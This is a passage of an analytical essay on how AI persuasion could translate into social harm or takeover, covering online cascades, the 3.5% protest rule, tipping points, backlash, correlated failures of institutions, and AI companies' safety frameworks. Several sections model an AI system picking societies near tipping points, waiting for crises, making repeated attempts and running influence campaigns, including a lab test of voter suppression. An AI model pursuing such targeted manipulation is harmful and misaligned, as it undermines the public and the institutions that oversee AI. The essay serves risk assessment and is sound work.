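Rare events can still matter if they are big enough. Most bird flu viruses that jump to a human spread no further, but the 1918 pandemic infected more than 500 million people. Goel and colleagues tested whether rare, large cascades similarly account for much of the adoption online, and found that they do not. In each of the seven domains they studied, less than 10% of adoptions belonged to cascades of more than ten people. For four of the seven, they had to infer who influenced whom from the order in which connected people adopted. Friends often like the same things anyway, so those figures probably overstate how much people influenced one another.

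*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) followed about a billion Twitter cascades that began with links to news, videos, images and petitions posted between July 2011 and June 2012. Every ten new posts led to about three reposts in total, a social multiplier of 1.3. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 people, and viral hits were closer to one in a million.

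The researchers also measured how the popular items had spread, using structural virality, which is the average number of steps between any two people in a cascade. It is 1.98 if 99 people repost one celebrity, and 33.7 if 100 people form a chain, each reposting the one before. Among images and videos with 10,000 or more reposts, the median was below 3, so most of their popularity came from one or a few accounts with huge audiences. Petitions spread through longer chains, with a median between 7 and 8, perhaps because few large accounts promote them. An item's popularity barely predicted how it had spread.

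*Social Contagion* (2012) describes earlier studies in which forwarded emails and product recommendations usually stopped after a few steps. One explanation is that each step reaches people who have less in common with the original sender. *Online Social Network Analysis* (2015), a survey, also describes large cascades as rare, but adds that any user could start one.

For an AI system that spreads a message by persuading people to repost it, these results suggest adding about 30% to the direct effect rather than multiplying it by thousands. They are much less useful for estimating the effect of an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, which can reach a large audience without a chain of reposts. They are also a poor guide to strikes and protests, where joining can involve risk or sacrifice and people respond to how many others have joined. The estimated multiplier for militia violence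 in Rwanda was 3.7, compared with about 1.3 for reposting.

Goel and colleagues mention some exceptions. Email viruses spread around the world because they forward themselves without anyone's consent. Survey researchers who pay participants to recruit others get chains many generations long, and one internet chain letter appears to have spread for hundreds of generations. An AI system that could pay recruiters, or send instructions that other AI agents forwarded automatically, might therefore spread a message further than an ordinary post would.

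### The 3.5% rule

The best-known threshold for protests is much higher than most online cascades suggest is achievable. According to the 3.5% rule, no government has survived a campaign against it in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at the peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. The "No Kings" protests of October 2025 drew nearly 7 million, or 2%.

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth proposed the rule in 2013, using data collected with Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or change who controlled a territory. According to Commons Library, a resource site for activists, the researchers measured participation by the number of people at the largest single event, rather than the total who took part over the years. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved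 its full goals within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

Chenoweth (2020), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the 3.5% figure a description of past movements and a rule of thumb. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Brunei is another exception. Both countries were small monarchies with powerful foreign allies, Saudi Arabia for Bahrain and Britain for Brunei. Most nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5%.

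If 3.5% were a tipping point, success should be rare below it and common above it. But some campaigns have succeeded below 3.5%, which fits a gradual rise in the chance of success better than a sudden jump. A short record of successes above 3.5% would also prove little. Even if 20 out of 20 campaigns had succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

Chenoweth also points out that organisation, momentum and strategy often come before high turnout and probably matter as much. Many more people usually support a movement than join its protests. An AI system that brought 3.5% of a population to one demonstration without that wider support would match the figure but lack much of what made earlier movements succeed. Commons Library quotes Chenoweth's warning that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people aim for 3.5%.

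Researchers also dispute what the underlying data show. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's claim that nonviolent campaigns succeed much more often than violent ones. They report that some results were misstated and that reasonable changes to the statistical model remove nonviolent campaigns' clear advantage. They did not test the 3.5% figure. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the original results but discusses how researchers may have missed campaigns by looking where information was easiest to find. Small movements that failed early are the most likely to be missing, and leaving them out makes estimates of the success rate too high.

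### When a sudden change is not a tipping point

The term "social tipping point" has spread well beyond the models it came from. The political scientist Manjana Milkoreit warned in 2023 that researchers, especially those studying responses to climate change, were overusing it. In 2018 she and her colleagues had proposed four requirements for a tipping point: there is more than one stable state, the change is out of proportion to its cause, feedback drives the change, and the change is hard to reverse.

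Many sudden changes fail this test. The count in a close election, for instance, involves no feedback. A video that 10 million people watch in a day may simply have appeared on a popular site, and interest in it usually fades without leaving the audience in a new stable state. Goel and colleagues point out that advertising can produce the same S-shaped growth curve as person-to-person spread, so the curve alone can't identify a cascade. If there were a sharp tipping point, most popular items should have been either pure broadcasts or clearly viral, but Goel and colleagues found every mixture of the two. They conclude that the popular notion of a tipping point is largely irrelevant to the events they studied.

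If a sudden change came from an outside shock, such as a war or a banking crisis, a little persuasion beforehand might not have produced it. An analyst who counted every abrupt change in history as a tipping point would therefore overestimate how easily societies tip, and so how much an AI system could do by persuading people.

### Fading and saturation

The follow-up studies described earlier show that most of an AI conversation's effect disappears within months. For a campaign trying to start a cascade, this fading makes the pace of recruitment as important as the total. Suppose a movement can sustain itself once 12% of the population is active, and until then only the campaign brings people in. If the campaign recruits 2% of the population a week and nobody leaves, the movement reaches 12% in six weeks. If a fifth of the active members drop out each week, it levels off at 10%, below the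 threshold. With the same dropout rate, recruiting 3% a week would reach the threshold in eight weeks.

Fading therefore flattens the response curve for a slow campaign and merely delays a fast one. It leaves the tipping point itself at 12%.

Saturation occurs when a campaign runs out of people it can persuade. Suppose 100,000 people in a city are open to a message, and each round of contact persuades 30% of those who remain. The first round persuades 30,000, the second 21,000 and the third 14,700. Ten rounds persuade about 97,000 people, while a proportional estimate based on the first round would give 300,000.

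Saturation also flattens the response curve, but it prevents a step outcome only if the threshold is higher than the number of people who can be persuaded. The first round may be enough to flip the city's election if that takes 20,000 votes, whereas no number of rounds would be enough if it takes 150,000. But the persuadable group can grow, because a frightening event can make people reconsider views that no argument could previously change.

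### When the public or its opponents push back

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. He represented the public's demand for more of a policy as

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of the policy people want and P is the amount they have. In American data on defence and social spending, he found that support for further increases fell after spending rose.

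Suppose voters want AI regulation at 60 on a strictness scale from 0 to 100, and the law is at 50, so their demand for stricter rules is 10. If an AI system persuades legislators to cut the law to 30 but voters still want 60, demand rises to 30 and politicians face more pressure to reverse the cut. If the system also persuades voters to want only 30, demand falls to zero and the pressure to reverse the cut disappears. The thermostat therefore doesn't protect against persuasion that lastingly changes what voters want.

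Over several years, this feedback flattens the response curve for the strictness of a law. It works slowly because voters have to notice the change and then find a candidate who would undo it. Many would never hear about a technical amendment to a safety standard. The public would react too late to a decision that nobody can reverse, such as giving an AI system permanent control of a weapon.

Backlash is stronger than a thermostat's correction because it can leave the persuader worse off than before. People may resent being manipulated, and the experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described earlier suggests that they already trust an organisation less if it uses AI to contact them. The risk grows with the size of a covert campaign. If each conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the campaign, 10,000 conversations carry a 9.5% risk and 100,000 carry a 63% risk. News of the exposure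 can reach millions of people the campaign never contacted.

A proportional estimate based on a small, undetected campaign would be too high for a large one, because backlash shrinks the gain from each increase in scale and can eventually turn it into a loss. Backlash can also start a cascade. Commons Library says nonviolent campaigns succeed partly because they can make repression backfire, so that a government's attempt to crush a protest brings the protesters more support.

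Opponents can also run their own campaigns. If they cancel 70% of every shift, the response curve remains straight but is only 30% as steep. If they instead create a group of people who will not change their minds, they shift the tipping point, as the defending group did in the naming game. Opponents need time to organise, so a reply that takes a week is useful against a six-month campaign but comes too late to counter a false story released two days before a vote.

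### Several majorities over time

Many political systems require more than one vote for a major change. Repealing a federal law in the United States usually requires the agreement of both chambers of Congress and the president, and only about a third of the Senate faces election every two years. Suppose the side an AI system promotes has a 20% chance of winning each of three votes, and the results are independent. Its chance of winning all three is 0.20³, or 0.8%. If more persuasion doubles its chance in each vote to 40%, its chance of winning all three rises to 6.4%, eight times as high.

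Requiring separate majorities therefore makes success much less likely but also makes the response curve steeper, so an analyst who extrapolated from a weaker campaign would underestimate a stronger one. If the votes are years apart, the change also takes longer, so persuasion has to last or be repeated, and opponents have time to respond.

The same arrangement helps anyone who wants to prevent a change, so institutions that protect existing safeguards well can also make new ones hard to create. An AI system trying to stop a new safety law would need to block it in only one of the three votes. With a 20% chance of blocking it in each, the system would succeed 49% of the time.

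### Would society adapt in time?

People who debate AI takeover disagree about how well these defences would hold against an AI somewhat more persuasive than any human. According to one view, power resembles an efficient market, in which competitors quickly take any easy opportunity. An attacker can suddenly take control of secure software, but people notice strange events, change their behaviour and resist. An AI's new method of persuasion would stop working as people learned to recognise it, and rivals would copy it.

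The opposing view is based on cases of people who did take over countries. Lenin failed for years until the First World War gave him an opportunity, and an AI system could also wait for one. It could support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. It might also help destabilise a society that was too stable to take over, or exploit a crisis that AI had caused, such as mass unemployment.

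One reply is that successful dictators, like viral videos, are a selected sample. People who cite these dictators as evidence concede that most people with such ambitions fail, but they answer that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which suggests more than luck. Some people who failed also had written plans, though, so this evidence would be convincing only if planners succeeded more often than others who wanted power just as much.

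The proponents also point to users who became so attached to a chatbot that they acted against their own interests. These cases show that some people are highly susceptible, but not how many others would be affected as systems improve. Saturation is a reason to expect the most susceptible people to be affected first.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether defenders learn from failed attempts. If failures go unnoticed, an AI system can keep trying, and its chance of eventually succeeding grows. If each failure teaches defenders something, society may become better protected over time. Evidence that the same persuasive technique became weaker as people gained experience with it, or that investigators regularly exposed covert campaigns before they could be repeated, would support the view that society becomes better protected. Evidence that appeals that had failed in calm conditions succeeded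 during a crisis, or that failed campaigns usually came to light only years later, would support the view that repeated attempts favour the AI system.

Some historical evidence supports the claim that people learn to counter new methods. Commons Library reports that Chenoweth attributes a recent fall in the success of mass movements, both violent and nonviolent, to governments adapting to them. Authoritarian rulers have learned from one another and trained their forces not to defect. But in this case the people who learned were already in power. After a takeover, the same kind of learning could help an AI system's human allies suppress resistance.

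Other evidence suggests that damping often fails once a society is under strain. Political scientists at the V-Dem Institute in Sweden studied 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which a democracy began to lose its freedoms. Nearly 70% ended in authoritarian rule, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). That figure doesn't apply to stable democracies, because the study counts only countries where the decline had already begun. The magazine also reports that most countries whose democracies broke down later recovered, especially in the last 30 years. That pattern would offer little reassurance if an AI system used the period of authoritarian rule to make its power permanent.

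Several defences can fail for the same reason. In the example with three votes, the risk was only 0.8% because the results were independent. If a crisis made all three follow the same public mood, the AI system's chance of winning them all would be 20%, even if it was no more persuasive than before. A government that used emergency powers could skip some of the votes, and if it also silenced its critics, nobody could run a counter-campaign. An estimate that multiplies the defences' chances of failure as if they were independent will be too optimistic in these conditions, and a patient AI system would wait for them.

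## Unknown tipping points and expected harm

In the threshold model described earlier, almost no one in a crowd takes part when the average threshold is 22%, while nearly everyone does when it is 21%. A proportional estimate is badly wrong for such a crowd, but only someone who knew the thresholds could predict where the jump would come. People who assess a real society can at best estimate how likely its tipping point is to lie at any given level. Averaging over the possible tipping points can turn a sudden jump into a nearly straight line, which is the best defence of proportional estimates.

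### Averaging over the possibilities

Let H be the harm if a society passes its tipping point, D the unknown distance to that point, and s the shift that a persuasion campaign causes. As with the margin in a close election, the shift matters only if D lies between 0 and s. The expected harm, meaning the average over all the possibilities weighted by their probabilities, is therefore

expected harm = H × P(0 < D ≤ s)

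Suppose the tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 20 percentage points away, and crossing it causes harm H. A 1-point shift covers a twentieth of that range, so it has a 5% chance of crossing the tipping point, and a 2-point shift has a 10% chance. For a shift of s points, up to 20, the expected harm is H × s/20, which is proportional to the shift even though the actual harm is either zero or H.

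Other distributions give nearly the same result for small shifts, as long as they are smooth. If the probability density stays within 20% of its starting value throughout the shift, the true change in probability is within 20% of a proportional estimate based on that starting value. *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example from the forecaster Nate Silver's election model. Adding half a point to Kamala Harris's margin in Pennsylvania raised her chance of winning the presidency from 47.7% to 48.7%, and adding a full point raised it to 49.6%. The two half-points raised her chance by almost the same amount, although in any actual election each would either have changed the winner or had no effect on who won.

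The derivation shows that the line is straight, but it doesn't give the slope, which depends on the assumed range. If the tipping point could be anywhere up to 40 points away instead of 20, every figure halves. Someone estimating expected harm without evidence about the range could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Chickens and T-shirts

Philosophers have debated the same reasoning for decades when asking whether one person's purchase or vote matters if only large numbers seem to change anything. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases don't trigger an order, but a shopper who has no idea how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering one for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of a purchase is one more chicken ordered. The expected effect is the same for any batch size T, since the shopper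 has a 1 in T chance of triggering an order for T chickens.

Strictly, whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If 67 people buy a chicken, none of them makes a difference, because 66 purchases would also have led to two orders. If 75 do, each of them makes a difference, because 74 purchases would have led to only two orders instead of three. Likewise, if a repeal passes by a single vote, each persuaded supporter was decisive, and an analyst who added up their individual effects would count one repeal many times.

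Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often know too much for this reasoning to work. His example is a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. The unsold shirts absorb ordinary changes in demand. The expected effect of buying a shirt on the number printed is therefore close to zero, whereas Kagan's reasoning would suggest an increase of about one.

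Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500. The chance that one more purchase is the 18,001st is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by the 5,000 extra shirts gives an expected effect of 0.00000006 shirts.

A safe majority that polls measure reliably is the equivalent of the buffer for persuasion. Budolfson argues that the chance of making a difference usually depends more on the distance to the tipping point than on the number of people involved.

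Kagan accepts that a shopper with exact information could know that his purchase would make no difference, so the dispute is about how much people actually know.

### How much uncertainty the defence needs

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, argue that shoppers know much less than the T-shirt example assumes. They start from an economic estimate that a million extra purchases, scattered across the United States, lead to about 760,000 extra chickens. They suppose that a well-informed shopper can predict the year's total consumption only to within a standard deviation of 10 million chickens. Even if production rises in sudden jumps, the shopper doesn't know how close the total will be to a jump, so the jumps average out in the expected effect of a purchase.

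They also prove a lower limit on the expected effect of one purchase. The probability that consumption falls within a band one million wide around the most likely figure is 0.04. If a million purchases never lead to more than two million extra chickens, one purchase adds at least 0.76 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.68 chickens in expectation, which is close to the average of 0.76. The limit is useless in the T-shirt example because sales almost always fall within a band much narrower than the distance to the next change in production.

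Waste alone does not create a protective buffer. Isaacs and colleagues describe a shop that always orders a thousand chickens more than it expects to sell. It throws many away, but its order still rises by one when expected sales rise by one. Losing information along the supply chain reduces the effect of a single purchase but does not eliminate it. If only 10% of shops' messages reach the wholesaler and 10% of the wholesaler's reach the farm, 99% of the effect is lost, whether the change is one purchase or a million. Similarly, if few persuaded voters ever contact a legislator, the response curve is less steep but still straight.

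A very small probability is also only as reliable as the model that produced it. In the T-shirt example, suppose there is a 1% chance of an unusual month in which sales are equally likely to be anything from 10,000 to 30,000. The expected effect of one purchase then rises to about 0.0025 shirts, which is roughly 40,000 times the earlier figure but still far less than one. *Utilitarianism and Voting* similarly criticizes one estimate of the chance that a single vote decides an election. The model behind that estimate puts the probability of an upset at 8.84 × 10⁻²⁶⁵³, about as likely as a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. Models produce such figures when they treat voters as independent coin tosses with an exactly known bias, but no forecaster knows the bias exactly.

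In the ethical debate, a shopper decides about one chicken, but an AI system could decide about millions of conversations together, so the buffer should be compared with the effect of the whole campaign. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) raises a similar question about Budolfson's buffers, namely how many people would have to act together to breach them. A buffer of 3 points makes a single conversation nearly harmless, but a campaign that moves opinion by 5 points would breach it.

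The other difference is less favourable to the defence. Economists have measured the average effect of a purchase, so Isaacs and colleagues can say that one purchase has roughly that effect. But nobody has measured how much a large shift in opinion changes the probability of an AI takeover, so an estimator who accepts their argument still has no figure to replace 0.76.

### Large shifts

The chance of crossing a tipping point can rise in proportion to the size of a shift only until it reaches 100%. If the tipping point lies somewhere within the next 20 points, a 20-point shift is certain to cross it, and a further 10 points add nothing to the chance. A proportional estimate would give the 30-point shift a 150% chance, which is impossible.

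When the tipping point is probably far away, the error goes in the opposite direction. Suppose the best estimate of the distance is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 3. A 1-point shift then has about a 0.09% chance of crossing the tipping point, and multiplying by ten gives 0.9% for a 10-point shift. The true chance is about 50%, more than 50 times as high.

### Choosing where to push

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the size of the shift is independent of where the tipping point lies. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument needs a similar assumption. Independence would not hold if an AI system chose its targets.

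Knowing when a tipping point is near can let someone do much more harm with each action. Suppose the butcher in Kagan's example has a light on the counter that turns yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order. Someone who wanted to cause as much harm as possible would buy only when the light was yellow, and each purchase would then add 25 chickens, which is 25 times the average effect of a purchase.

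Now suppose there are ten societies, each with a tipping point equally likely to be anywhere up to 20 points away, and an AI system can shift opinion in only one of them. The table shows the system's chance of tipping a society if it picks one at random and if it knows which one is closest to tipping.

| Shift it can cause | Random choice | Closest society |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 5% | 40% |
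| 2 points | 10% | 65% |
| 4 points | 20% | 89% |

A 1-point shift is eight times as dangerous with good information as it is on average. Good information adds less to larger shifts, because they would succeed in more places without it.

Public election forecasts can help a campaign target the states where a vote matters most. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated that a vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election in the four most favourable states, compared with 1 in 60 million on average. Neyman reports that in Silver's 2024 model, a vote in Pennsylvania was 8.2 times as valuable as the average vote. Targeting therefore multiplied the effect of a vote by about six to eight compared with the average.

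Most of the gain from choosing where to campaign comes from avoiding states where a vote is very unlikely to be decisive. For the 2016 election, the forecaster pakremp put the chance of a decisive vote at 1 in 1 million in New Hampshire and 1 in 30 billion in Oklahoma, a ratio of 30,000. But the estimates for Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Michigan, which decided the election, were between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 3 million, and those for several other states were at least as high. Neyman points out that a campaigner who followed a leading forecast in August 2016 would have gone to New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire.

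Forecasters have better information if they wait. Neyman first estimated that one extra vote in Pennsylvania had a 1 in 3.4 million chance of deciding the 2024 election. A week before election day, he raised the estimate to about 1 in 1 million because the race was still close and there was less time for surprises.

However, opponents can read the same forecasts, so a persuader who targets the obvious place will meet the most competition there. By mid-September 2024, the two sides had booked nearly $137 million of advertising in Pennsylvania, over a quarter of the total for the seven main swing states, according to Good Morning America's *The 2024 election could come down to a single tipping-point state*.

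There are no comparably good public forecasts of strikes, protests or refusals to obey orders, because people hide what they would do. This makes accurate targeting harder for everyone, but perhaps less so for an AI assistant that thousands of employees confide in. Its conversations might reveal that a ministry was close to a mass refusal before any pollster or minister knew. No experiment has tested whether an assistant could predict such a refusal, and this would be one of the more useful things to find out.

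### Many attempts

An attempt with a 2% chance of success looks unimportant, but an AI system could make many. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

An assessor who considered only one of the 50 attempts would underestimate the chance of a takeover by a factor of 32. Multiplying 2% by 50 gives 100%, which is too high. The multiplication correctly gives an average of one success per 50 attempts, but that average includes series with two or more successes, and a takeover needs to succeed only once. The difference is negligible for a few attempts: the chance for five is 9.6%, compared with 10% by multiplication.

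The 64% figure assumes that each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. Suppose an AI system pushes the same society 50 times by the same amount, and each push fades completely before the next. If the tipping point doesn't move and the first push fails to reach it, the other 49 will fail too, so the total chance remains 2%. Repetition raises the total chance when the system can try different societies or wait for conditions to change.

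### Failures with a common cause

Correlation between failures can matter more than any other part of the calculation. Suppose ten institutions, such as regulators, courts and AI companies, could each help stop a takeover attempt unless an AI system persuades them to stand aside. Each has a 10% chance of failing, so on average one fails, but a catastrophe requires at least eight to fail.

If the failures are independent, the chance of eight or more is about 4 in 10 million. If all ten depend on one cause, so that they fail together or not at all, the chance is 10%, which is about 270,000 times as high. Each institution is equally reliable in both cases, and the average number of failures is still one.

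Partial correlation is enough to raise the risk enormously. Suppose a crisis has a 10% chance of happening, and each institution has a 55% chance of failing in a crisis and a 5% chance otherwise. Each institution's overall chance of failing is still 10%, and the correlation between any two is only 0.25, but the chance of a catastrophe is about 1%. Institutions that rely on the same AI assistant for summaries and advice might be correlated in this way even without a crisis.

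A real forecast shows a milder version of this effect. Neyman explains that Silver's model gave Donald Trump about a 7.5% chance of winning Pennsylvania by less than a point, and a 9% chance of winning the electoral college by fewer electoral votes than Pennsylvania has. If these events were independent, both would happen about 0.7% of the time. The model's probability for both was about 2%, because a close result in Pennsylvania usually accompanies a close result nationally.

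Correlation also determines whether the risk of catastrophe grows in proportion to each institution's chance of failing. Suppose more persuasive AI doubles that chance, from 10% to 20%. With a single common cause, the risk of catastrophe also doubles, from 10% to 20%. With independent failures, it rises about 210-fold, from 4 in 10 million to 8 in 100,000. A common cause therefore makes catastrophe far more likely, but it also makes a proportional estimate of the increase more accurate.

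The effect reverses when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If any of the ten institutions could by itself give an AI system irrevocable power, the chance of catastrophe would be 65% with independent failures and 10% with a common cause. An estimator therefore has to know how many failures a catastrophe requires to tell whether correlation raises or lowers the risk.

### When a proportional estimate is too low or too high

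The direction of the error depends on what the estimator multiplies as well as on the conditions.

| Condition | What the estimator scales up | Proportional estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Small shift, very uncertain distance to the tipping point | The slope at current conditions | About right |
| Small shift, tipping point reliably far away | The average effect of large shifts | Too high |
| Shift large enough to reach a distant tipping point | The effect of a small shift | Too low |
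| Shift larger than the whole range of possible distances | The effect of a small shift | Too high |
| AI system can tell which societies are close to tipping | The effect on an average society | Too low |
| Many independent attempts, one success is enough | The chance of success per attempt | Too high |
| Many independent failures needed, each becoming likelier | The present risk of catastrophe | Too low |
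| All failures share one cause | The present risk of catastrophe | About right |

An estimator could choose between the first four rows by comparing past forecasts with what happened. If forecasts of support for a policy typically miss by 5 points, a half-point shift is small compared with that error, but a 10-point shift isn't. Forecast errors on calm issues will understate the uncertainty in a crisis, so the comparison should include some events that surprised forecasters.

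Researchers could measure the value of targeting by giving an AI system the information available before past strikes, votes or protests and asking it to rank the places most likely to tip. They would need to use events that were not in the system's training data. If the places it ranked highest tipped no more often than randomly chosen ones, the average would be a fair estimate for a targeted campaign. If they tipped eight times as often, the estimate should be about eight times as high.

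To estimate how correlated failures are, researchers would have to test institutions together. In the example with ten institutions, two independent ones would both fail in 1% of joint tests, while two with a correlation of 0.25 would both fail in 3.25%. Over 400 joint tests, that is an average of 4 double failures compared with 13, a difference researchers could usually detect. They would also have to test larger groups, under the conditions most likely to make them fail together, because the same results for pairs can occur with different risks of catastrophe. If all ten institutions either failed together or held together a quarter of the time, and were independent otherwise, pairs would fail together just as often as in the crisis example, but the chance of a catastrophe would be 2.5% instead of 1%.

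## What published AI risk assessments assume

Few published assessments state how persuasion leads to harm, so most cannot be too low or too high in the ways just described. AI companies tend to describe either how strongly a model could change minds or how bad the consequences would be, without a calculation that connects the two. Writers on AI takeover connect them, but mostly in stories without numbers.

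### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model acquires them. OpenAI's first framework, a 2023 beta, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and graded each from low to critical. The critical level for persuasion, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, required content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that went against their interests.

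That trigger is a very large effect per person, far above any in the experiments described earlier. A much weaker system could still change the result of a close election. The trigger is better suited to the risk of a system preventing its own shutdown, because a system that could convince almost anyone could probably also convince the one engineer who can switch it off not to do so.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its *Preparedness Framework*, stating that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion." The five criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI refers to this definition but does not assess persuasion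 against each criterion.

Two of the criteria depend on the response curve. A risk counts as measurable only if tests closely track its potential for severe harm, and a persuasion score can do that only if someone knows how harm grows with persuasion. The last criterion requires immediate or irreversible harm. A slow shift in opinion is not immediate, and it may be reversible until it passes a tipping point. A company applying the criteria could therefore exclude a risk for years because its harm arrives late.

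OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, and said it would continue to ban political manipulation and investigate influence operations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to respond but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The OpenAI document also created a list of research categories for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to that list and could have done the same with persuasion.

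OpenAI still uses this framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) applies the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity to the company's model Astra.

### Manipulation returns through regulation

Company documents soon covered persuasion again, under the name "harmful manipulation", largely because of new laws. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to always identify four risks: manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) summarises these requirements.

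Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added manipulation after the EU completed the code. Microsoft defines manipulation as a model's ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs "at scale", but has not set a threshold. The same document describes four levels of capability for offensive cyberoperations.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. It describes manipulation in terms of the campaigns a model could serve, such as influence operations and election interference, so the trigger has moved from an effect on one person to an attempt to change a social outcome. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

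A good argument for monitoring is that a company can see how many people a campaign on its service is trying to reach and whether accounts are working together. A persuasion experiment can't reveal either, and exposure, as described earlier, usually matters more than persuasiveness. But the company can't learn from monitoring how close an election is or how near a ministry is to a mass refusal. It could watch a campaign grow steadily without knowing that the next thousand conversations would have a much larger effect than the previous thousand.

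Version 3.2 of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company dates to April 2026, has no threshold for persuasion. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. According to Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments, a separate compliance framework assesses harmful manipulation.

One of Anthropic's tests goes beyond the effect on a single person. In *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a version of Claude Mythos Preview with reduced safety training ran influence campaigns on simulated social media, including one to discourage people from voting. Simulated moderators and opponents pushed back, so the test covered some of the damping that persuasion experiments leave out. It measured whether the model could carry out a campaign, but not how many real voters would have stayed at home.

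### Google DeepMind's threshold

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines an effect on people and a scale of harm in a single threshold. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google's baseline for the additional harm is a world without generative AI.

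Google links persuasion to harm only through the word "reasonably", and doesn't say how far beliefs must move, in how many people, or how the harm grows with either. A reviewer at the research organisation GovAI similarly remarks in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company could better justify the levels it has chosen. The phrase "expected harm" is sensible because it lets an assessor average over tipping points that nobody can locate. But the assessor would need a probability for each possible location, and Google doesn't provide any.

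The tests cover only the first half of the threshold, which is whether the model changes beliefs. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment that measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a source without AI, an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI without such instructions. The researchers then measured attitudes again and tested behaviour. Even if the effect were large, someone would still have to judge whether the change in beliefs could cause severe harm.

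Google assumes that harm from manipulation would come relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so it argues against very costly security measures for such a model. Whether society would adapt in time is disputed, as described earlier, and it would have little chance to respond to a lie spread just before an election.

The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. A misaligned model that manipulated people for its own ends would fall under a different part of the framework, whose first level concerns the model's awareness of its situation and its ability to evade oversight. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise mentions social engineering as one component of a model's ability to act alone over long periods. The persuasion most relevant to a takeover is therefore mainly covered outside the categories named after persuasion.

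| Assessment | What it looks for | Type of trigger | Link from persuasion to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Ability to convince almost anyone to act | Effect per person | None in the critical level |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Persuasion excluded | None | None |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Influence operations and election interference | Social outcome | Not yet estimated |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Changed beliefs and severe expected harm | Effect per person and scale of harm | Assumed |
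| Microsoft, February 2026 | Distorted behaviour or beliefs at scale | Scale of persuasion | Not yet set |
| Anthropic's campaign test, 2026 | Ability to run a simulated campaign | Campaign capability | Covers platform defences, not voters |

Public bodies have focused on evidence rather than on setting triggers. The UK AI Security Institute contributed to the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which measure effects per person. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, but that its documented use for manipulation is not yet widespread. Neither finding establishes how much harm would follow if such use became widespread.

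### Numbers in the takeover arguments

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) gives the most explicit figures for persuasion and describes three kinds of hypothetical system. The first is a highly competent persuader. After talking with it for as long as they liked, about half of people would trust it above their other sources for at least the next few days, even though they knew it might be lying. The second is a companion that bonds with its user over months and influences them as much as a charismatic partner would. The third is an assistant that earns trust by being right about everyday matters, until the user lets it filter the news.

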